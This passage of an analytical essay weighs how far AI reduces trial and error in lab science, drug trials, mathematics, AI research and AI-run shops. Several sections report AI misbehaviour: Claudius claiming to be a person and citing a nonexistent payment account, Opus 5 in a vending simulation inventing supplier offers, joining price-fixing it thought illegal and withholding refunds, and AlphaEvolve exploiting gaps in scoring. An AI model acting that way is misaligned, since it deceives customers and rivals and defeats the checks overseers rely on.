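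In 2021, Benjamin Shields and colleagues compared a program with 50 chemists at improving the yield of a chemical reaction. They measured the yield under 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration, and turned the results into a game. Each player picked five combinations at a time and saw their yields before picking the next five. The chemists' prior knowledge helped them do better on the first five, which the program chose at random. But the program made better use of the feedback, and by about the fifteenth experiment it had overtaken the chemists' average.

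The largest reductions in trial and error come from protein design. In 2023, Joseph Watson and colleagues at the University of Washington used the AI RFdiffusion to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, and used AlphaFold to discard designs that looked unlikely to work. In the laboratory, 19% of the remaining designs bound their target, about a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method. That means about five tests per success instead of about 500. The tests showed only that the proteins bind, though, and a useful drug has to do much more.

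As in Luuk's simulations, these ratios depend heavily on how poor the method used for comparison is. King's robot looks 100 times as good as chance but only three times as good as a simple rule.

### GPT-5 runs a laboratory

OpenAI's best-known laboratory project, on cell-free protein synthesis, had no such comparison. To make proteins without living cells, technicians break cells open and mix the resulting liquid, called lysate, with salts, sugars, DNA that encodes the protein, and other ingredients. The ingredients interact in so many ways that nobody can calculate the best recipe.

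In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each. Robots made four copies of every mixture, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each copy produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. The goal was to make the protein as cheaply as possible.

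| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples and relied on its training |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | It got web access, analysis tools, more data and the paper on the previous record; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
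| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected designs with an expert marking scheme |

The rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures, but the paper gives a total of 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports over 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. After six months, the best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% below the $698 implied by the previous record. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

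This was large-scale trial and error. If only one mixture in 10,000 could beat the record, a random selection of 29,527 mixtures would still have about a 95% chance of including at least one that could. Without random or standard designs for comparison, nobody can tell whether GPT-5's choices saved any experiments, or how many.

The costs show how hard it is to separate GPT-5's contribution from the staff's:

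cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

The record recipe cost $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 a gram. The new one produced 3.04 grams at $422 a gram, so it must have cost about $1,283 per litre. At the old yield, that cheaper mixture would have lowered the price to about $535 a gram, and the higher yield lowered it further to $422. But lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the old cost, and the laboratory's standard setup already used less of both than the record recipe. Much of the saving on the mixture therefore did not come from GPT-5. GPT-5 did find recipes that made more protein from less lysate and DNA, with help from the staff's better preparation.

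The best evidence that GPT-5's knowledge replaced some trials is its list of suggested ingredients. Before it saw the paper on the previous record, it had proposed several ingredients that were critical to that record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. But its list left out nicotinamide, which was in every top recipe.

Scoring GPT-5's designs before choosing which to test didn't obviously help. In the early rounds, a second AI scored them in the role of a senior scientist, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. In rounds 3 and 4, the laboratory chose at random from GPT-5's valid designs, and costs still fell.

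People wrote the robots' programs, bought and prepared the ingredients, and loaded the machines. They also had to make the feedback usable, because copies of the same mixture could differ by more than 40% in early tests, as GPT-5 wrote in its notes. Staff changed the stock solutions, by hand where necessary, and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

The chemistry took little of the six months. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, if a laboratory can run all the plates in a round at once. Faster robots and fewer breakdowns could shorten a project like this a great deal, which isn't true of an experiment on ageing mice. But the results may not apply to many other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on 12 others, only six reached a level that a standard test could detect.

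A robotic laboratory can also go wrong quickly if its feedback is bad. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 planned new materials in 17 days. A-Lab used AI to help identify each product from its X-ray pattern. The next year, Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had misread many of them and that none of the materials was new. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered versions of known materials.

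### From molecules to patients

Drug development shows the limits of prediction, because every new drug has to pass a similar series of tests. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it. Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and phase III trials test this in more patients.

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to develop rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. It used one program to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and another to design molecules that block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development in about 18 months. Insilico says its projects typically make and test 60 to 200 molecules each, whereas conventional projects often make thousands.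 It didn't run a conventional project alongside for comparison.

The trials in people had no such shortcut. After tests in 78 healthy volunteers, the drug went into a phase IIa trial in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes 71 patients in four groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo, for up to 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml in those who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

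Chance could explain this apparently large effect, because each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Combining them gives a rough interval for the difference of −11 to 249 ml, which includes zero. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about twice as many patients per group. AJMC also reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

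One successful molecule is weak evidence about AI-designed drugs in general. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many such drugs had succeeded in clinical trials up to 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports their results as 21 successes among 24 drugs in phase I, or about 88%, and four among ten in phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical success rates at 40% to 65% for phase I and about 40% for phase II.

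If the usual phase I rate is 52%, the middle of that range, getting one drug through phase II takes an average of 4.8 phase I trials and 2.5 phase II trials. With the AI rate in phase I, it would take 2.9 phase I trials, about two fewer, but the same number of phase II trials, which are larger and more expensive.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs. Success in Phase II also depends on whether the target matters for the disease, because a drug can block its target perfectly and still not help the patient. If the target is new, nobody has yet seen what happens when a drug acts on it in people.

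But the phase I advantage may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Rentosertib is an exception, at least according to the doctor leading its phase III trial, who says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The phase II figure is even less certain, because with four successes out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. More recently, IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and analyses data on them, found a phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies.

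Developers can avoid some trials by learning from trials that others have run. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia, another AI drug company, stopped work on a drug after a competitor's trial data, rather than any computation, suggested that the approach had little effect.

The most successful medical prediction by an AI so far may be that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, would treat Covid-19. Researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, suggested it in February 2020 after using AI to search the medical literature. The drug's makers had already tested its safety for arthritis, so doctors could quickly test whether it helped. The British RECOVERY trial later gave it to about half of more than 8,000 hospital patients, and 12% of them died, compared with 14% of the others. By the sample-size formula for the blood pressure drug, detecting such a difference takes about 4,400 patients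 per group. The AI search identified the drug within weeks of the outbreak, but it could not have reduced the number of patients needed to detect the drug's effect.

### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models can replace some of the practice people need to learn to do experiments. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a series of biology tasks. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with language models finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

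With only nine successes in total, the result is very uncertain. It is compatible with the language models making people anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that the language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

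So the trial rules out a very large benefit from those models but not a moderate one. By the same sample-size formula, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would take more than 300 people per group. The result fits the idea that some laboratory skill is tacit but doesn't establish it, because a model's advice can also fail when it is wrong. Newer models might give better advice, and people may have become more skilled at using them.

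### An enzyme with two discoverers

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The data came from existing databases of DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 candidates, and Claude narrowed these down to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

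Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such an analysis. The agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours in total, equivalent to more than two years of continuous work, so they were fast partly because many ran at once. Running many agents at once is easy when they are searching data, because none has to wait for a culture to grow.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years but hadn't published the work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had used Claude for three years and shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists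 had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed. It also says Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The claimed discovery is the repeating pattern next to the enzyme. If Claude found this pattern independently, the case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to reread old data, since two groups got the same answer from it. If Claude had learned it from Mestre's team, the speed of the search would show very little about reasoning. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published its exact prompts or the models' training data.

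Nobody knows yet what the system does. The repeats next to the enzyme resemble those in CRISPR, whose function took biologists 20 years to establish. Amodei suspects the system is a new way of editing genes, but someone will have to test in a laboratory whether it can edit them.

### Which steps got shorter

AI has made it much faster to search existing data, predict protein shapes and design molecules. It can also reduce the number of laboratory tests, as in protein design, or make them faster to run, as at Ginkgo. Trials in patients have barely changed. IQVIA reports that the total time to develop a drug recently increased, matching the longest in the past decade.

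Rentosertib shows how much the time needed for testing and approval limits what faster drug design can gain. Insilico announced its choice of molecule in February 2021, and the first patient in the phase III trial received the drug in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the trial's leader as expecting approval three to four years after the start of phase III, if all goes well. That would be in 2029 or 2030, about nine years after the design was finished. Even if the AI had found the target and designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about 18 months sooner.

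Not all of those nine years are biologically necessary. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the trial should enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Finding patients, analysing results and getting approval therefore take up most of the three to four years, and AI or better organisation could shorten these steps. The 52 weeks are harder to cut, because the disease develops slowly and doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts.

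Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast trials can go under better conditions. The company and American government scientists chose the design in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, thanks to years of research on related viruses. The first volunteer got a dose in March, and a trial with 30,000 people showed in November that the vaccine worked. Governments had paid for factories in advance, companies had overlapped the trial phases, and the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. For Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade to come true, many other trials would have to speed up similarly, though most diseases don't spread that fast.

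## Evidence from software, AI research and business

Trials in patients take a long time because diseases develop slowly. A programmer can test a code change within seconds, and a mathematician may not need to test anything. Luuk, who argues that slow experiments would hold back even a superintelligence, treats purely digital work as the main exception. A shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn whether a new price was a good idea, even though running a shop looks easier than research mathematics.

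### Mathematics without experiments

Like AlphaProof, a mathematician in principle needs no information about the world, and trials can even mislead. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. Its estimate is too high for every number anyone has checked, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is too low for some larger numbers. The first of these is probably near 10³¹⁶, too large for any computer to reach by checking numbers one by one.

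FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI has improved at this kind of work. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best AI solved about 5% of them in July 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for Astra. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had also solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

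OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If GPT-5.4 Pro had benefited from this access, it should have done better on those 28, but it solved seven of them and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. This suggests that the access didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but it doesn't rule out that Astra benefited.

"Reasoning alone" also needs qualification. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier round in which the models could search the web and run code. This let them look up theorems that other people had proved and do calculations that would be hopeless by hand. Simon's being with unlimited powers of thought would need neither tool, but both save a real model a great deal of computation.

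In that round, GPT-5 Pro attempted the problems twice. Each attempt solved six, and together they solved eight different problems. For the problems that only one attempt solved, a user without the answer key would have had to work out which attempt was right.

### Revising an answer without feedback

A model could try to work that out by reviewing its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on the models of the time. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for mistakes, and then asked the question again. In a separate test they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The percentages of correct answers were:

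| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

A little algebra explains why reviewing is harder than it sounds. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, u the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and v the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Then

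new share = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

and the review helps only if v/u is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on school mathematics, that ratio is about 21. Even if it had repaired half of its mistakes, it would have lost ground by spoiling more than about one right answer in 42. The better a model already is, the more careful its reviews have to be.

The answer key sets u to zero, which accounts for much of the improvement in the last column. The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who knew that an answer was wrong and made two different guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% it reached.

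More thinking did help when the model started each attempt from scratch. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the school problems right with one answer, and 88.2% when it answered each problem nine times and its most common answer was used. When copies of the model debated one another and produced the same number of answers, they got only 83.0% right.

These results are now out of date. From late 2024, companies began to sell reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the method behind its version in January 2025. It gave a model problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that reached the correct answer. During training, the model's score on a hard school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to pause and reconsider its steps without anyone showing it how.

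Researchers disagreed for a while about how common it was for models to notice and correct their own mistakes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of freely available models and found that the models often corrected them, even without special training in long reasoning. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such corrections rare, but it does so to motivate a new method and reports no comparable measurement. By 2026 the sceptical position was hard to hold, because a model that couldn't notice its own mistakes would be unlikely to solve nearly all of Tier 4.

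A model can now revise its work without outside feedback, but only because it received an enormous amount of such feedback in training. Similarly, Fischer could avoid an opening because other players had lost with it. If the maker of a software library changed a function last week, a model can't discover this by rereading its work. It has to look up the change or run the code.

### Testing every attempt

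AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, runs the code every time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe its loop, which works roughly like this:

1. A person explains the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, which is another program that scores any attempt.
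2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes altered versions.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each version, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best versions go into the collection, along with some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. Then the loop starts again.

The language model can be wrong most of the time because the evaluator discards its failures. If one change in 100 is an improvement, 1,000 attempts yield about ten improvements, and each can build on the last. Without an evaluator, the model would have to identify the one good change in 100 by reasoning alone.

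AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program with a similar loop, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

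AlphaEvolve still relies on a lot of trial and error, but better thinking reduces the amount. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch, from 2023, used a weaker language model and needed millions of attempts on a problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. If each evaluation takes a second, 10,000 attempts run one after another take under three hours. If each took 52 weeks, the treatment period planned for rentosertib's phase III trial, they would take about 10,000 years. Nobody could use this loop in medicine without a much faster way to evaluate attempts, and medicine has no fast test that reliably predicts how patients will respond.

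An evaluator can also be wrong, like the world model in the example of the robot and the glass door. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, warns that it is very good at exploiting gaps in the scoring. For example, if the evaluator rounds too generously, AlphaEvolve will find a solution that is correct only after rounding.

People need trial and error to write a good evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The experts often learned what they wanted only when they saw an attempt that satisfied their instructions but was no use to them. AlphaEvolve can make attempts quickly, but refining the evaluator can go only as fast as people work.

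### Faster code and finished research

AI companies want to use AI to improve AI, and some of that work is easy to evaluate. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model, with the program's running time as feedback. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its best model at the time made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. It has estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

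The improvement in 11 months is striking, but the 52-fold speedup depends partly on how slow the original program was. The models can also run the code as often as they like, so we can't tell from the result whether they need fewer trials than before or make better use of many. Nor would a 52-fold speedup in training code speed up a laboratory's research by as much, because somebody still has to decide what to train and judge the results.

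In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two attempts to hand over that part as well. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including writing the code, running the experiments and producing results. The original researchers then judged both sets of results and rejected them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

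Two projects are very little evidence, and authors may be hard to please when the subject is their own paper. But the pattern fits what happened with AlphaEvolve. An agent learns at once from an error message that its code is broken, but it gets no message when the code runs perfectly and the experiment fails to answer the question. Many of Reed's software fixes had a milder form of the same problem, because they passed the tests but wouldn't have satisfied the maintainers.

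### Does computing power limit AI research?

AI research is digital, but some of its experiments are slow and very expensive. To find out whether an idea improves a leading model, a company may have to train one, which takes months and thousands of chips. Even so, leading researchers evidently don't expect to succeed by reasoning alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other unreleased work, not to the final training of its products.

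This matters for the prediction that AI could soon improve itself rapidly. A company could run a million copies of an AI researcher, but the copies would have to share the chips for their experiments. Whether progress would stall depends on how easily thinking can substitute for computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using figures on staff, wages and computing from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

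Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, this time dividing each company's computing power by what its largest model needed. A leading model of 2024 took vastly more computing to train than one of 2014, so a company with 1,000 times as many chips might not be able to run any more experiments at full size. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, so it is best read as zero or close to it. On this estimate, a million extra AI researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing.

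The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, and four companies over ten years are too small a sample to show which is right. Which estimate to believe depends on whether researchers need full-size experiments, and often they don't. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss quite accurately from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth as much computing power. But such predictions also depend on experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to obtain the formula that Patel used.

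Some ideas also look unimportant when tested on small models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, outperforms its predecessor by much more in large models than in small ones. A laboratory that could afford only small experiments might have underrated it. A very good theorist might have foreseen the difference, but no current theory of language models is good enough to make such predictions reliably. The elasticity could rise if a person or an AI developed one.

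### A shop in the lunchroom

In business, an agent has no evaluator that it can run at will. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the company's messaging system, while people did the physical work.

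Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and charged $3 for cola next to a fridge where staff could get the same cola free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

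Few of these mistakes came from a lack of trials. Claudius didn't need to test the market to see that $100 for a $15 soft drink was a good deal. It also got plenty of feedback and made poor use of it. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It could keep notes, but nothing made it consult them, and the underlying model didn't change as it gained experience.

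The people behind the project did learn. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that they moved Claudius to newer models, rewrote its instructions, and gave it a customer database, a proper web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. They let it collect payment before ordering. They also added an AI agent to handle custom T-shirts and hats, and another, named Seymour Cash, as manager. After these changes, the business rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London.

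Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure of looking up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. The company compares such rules to institutional memory, and these recorded lessons that Claudius had failed to remember.

The manager, Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses, so asking it to check Claudius was a little like asking GPT-3.5 to review its own answer.

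Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them at about the same time and the staff who were its customers also grew tired of haggling. New customers could still ruin the business. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters got their own machine with $1,000 to start, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

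### A year of simulated trade

Andon Labs also built a simulator, which lets an agent run a business without losing real money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. An agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that agents start with $500 and that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

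Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,182 in July 2026, the best result at the time. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, so Opus 5 earned around 18% of that. The comparison is rough because the $63,000 is a calculation, and no person has played through the full year.

Higher scores don't always mean better business sense. In the Arena, a version in which several agents compete, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July contest with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival offers to push down suppliers' prices and joined price-fixing schemes even though it had noted that they might be illegal. It also broke 11 truces with competitors and paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier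 model, behaved better than its predecessors but earned less.

In a real town, a supplier might call the rival to check the offer, customers who never got a refund would tell their friends, and a prosecutor might investigate the price-fixing. An agent trained in a simulator where these things rarely happen would learn that cheating works. The designers could add the missing consequences, but they would first have to know how often people really check, complain or sue. Anthropic thinks simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it opened a real shop.

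### Luna and Mona

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent based on Claude called Luna manages human staff and sells books, candles and snacks. Luna received $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. To cover the rent alone, the shop has to make about $250 a day after paying for its goods.

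Luna's shop was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent accounted for $30,000 of that. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". Like Claudius, it offered to use a payment account it didn't have. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

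*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and people had to remind it. More than a year after Claudius brought back its discounts, an agent in a similar job still needed people to help it act on its own decisions.

In April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas immediately saw what was wrong with each order, so Mona could have found out for less money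 by asking them first.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that by May the café had taken in over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of at least $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found little improvement in November. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales. Running the AI costs little compared with a clinical trial, but on many of those days it cost at least as much as the café took in.

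With so few customers, even a manager that learned perfectly would learn slowly. Suppose the café makes ten sales a day, and Mona wants to know whether a new menu would raise that to 12. If sales vary only by chance, and Mona accepts the same error rates as in the blood pressure trial, it has to try each menu for

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 12) / (12 − 10)² ≈ 43 days

Answering this one question would therefore take nearly three months, and the weather or a new café next door could still distort the comparison. A chain with 1,000 sales a day could detect the same 20% rise in about half a day per menu. Human owners of small cafés can't run such tests either. They rely on what they and others have learned elsewhere, and many of them still fail.

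These shops are poor evidence that AI can't run a business, because Andon Labs set them up to find faults, chose expensive or crowded markets, and has no comparable shops run by human managers. They are better evidence about where improvements come from. In every case the improvements came from new models, new tools or people who stepped in, and hardly any came from an agent drawing the right conclusion from its own results.

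### More code, few more releases

Programmers find out in seconds whether code runs, but wait months to find out whether anybody wants the product. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

The fixed-part formula for a ten-year project suggests how the two figures could be consistent. If writing code had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and fixing what they dislike. The 36% is only an illustration, because some of the extra activity may be code of little value or work on products that will come out later.

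Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no corresponding rise in downloads. Perhaps the new releases serve small groups of users, or people have no time for more software. A developer can't find out why by rerunning tests, and will have to ask people who didn't download the software.

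## Plans that must work the first time

Some plans allow no second attempt, because failure destroys the thing at stake, as when a lander crashes on Mars, or warns an opponent, as when a burglar sets off the alarm. The planner may learn a lot from such a failure, but too late to use it. A café that tries a bad menu, by contrast, can bring back the old one the next day.

### How people prepare for a single attempt

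People usually begin by testing everything short of the whole plan. NASA fired the first stage of its Saturn V moon rocket on a test stand, and the rocket's first flight, in 1967, succeeded. The Soviet Union built no such stand for its own moon rocket, the N1, so the first stage's 30 engines first ran together in flight, and all four launches failed.

A rehearsal can leave out an important detail. Before raiding Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan in 2011, American commandos practised on a full-size copy. The copy had wire fencing where the real compound had solid walls, so the rehearsals couldn't reveal how the walls would disturb the air under a hovering helicopter. During the raid, one helicopter lost lift and crash-landed. The raid still succeeded, partly because the planners had spare helicopters waiting.

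Planners also add safety margins. John Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be about six times as strong as necessary. During construction, a contractor secretly supplied weak wire, and much of it went into the cables and couldn't be removed. The engineers calculated that the cables were still at least four times as strong as necessary, so the margin covered a fraud Roebling hadn't foreseen, and the bridge still stands. But extra strength helps only against loads of roughly the expected kind. The Tacoma Narrows bridge was more than strong enough to withstand a steady wind, but it collapsed when the wind made its deck twist back and forth.

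A backup is another kind of margin. If a part fails with probability q, and a share β of its failures also hit an identical backup, the chance of losing both is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of two parts has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are fully independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures hit both parts, it is about one in 900. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation computers on its first flight in 1996, but both ran the same program from the older Ariane 4, and that program couldn't handle the new rocket's higher sideways speed. The computers shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

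If a planner can't foresee every fault, it helps to have a way to make corrections later. The Hubble telescope's main mirror turned out to have the wrong shape, and astronauts fitted corrective optics in 1993. The James Webb telescope is too far away for astronauts to reach, so NASA gave it a mirror made of 18 segments that controllers can adjust from Earth. But corrections can also go wrong. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* begins with Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years. Engineers then sent it new software to improve how its battery charged, but accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth and permanently lost contact with it.

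Planners can choose a design that requires less knowledge. Mars Pathfinder landed in 1997 by bouncing across the ground inside airbags, so its engineers didn't need to know exactly where the rocks were.

### The two bombs of 1945

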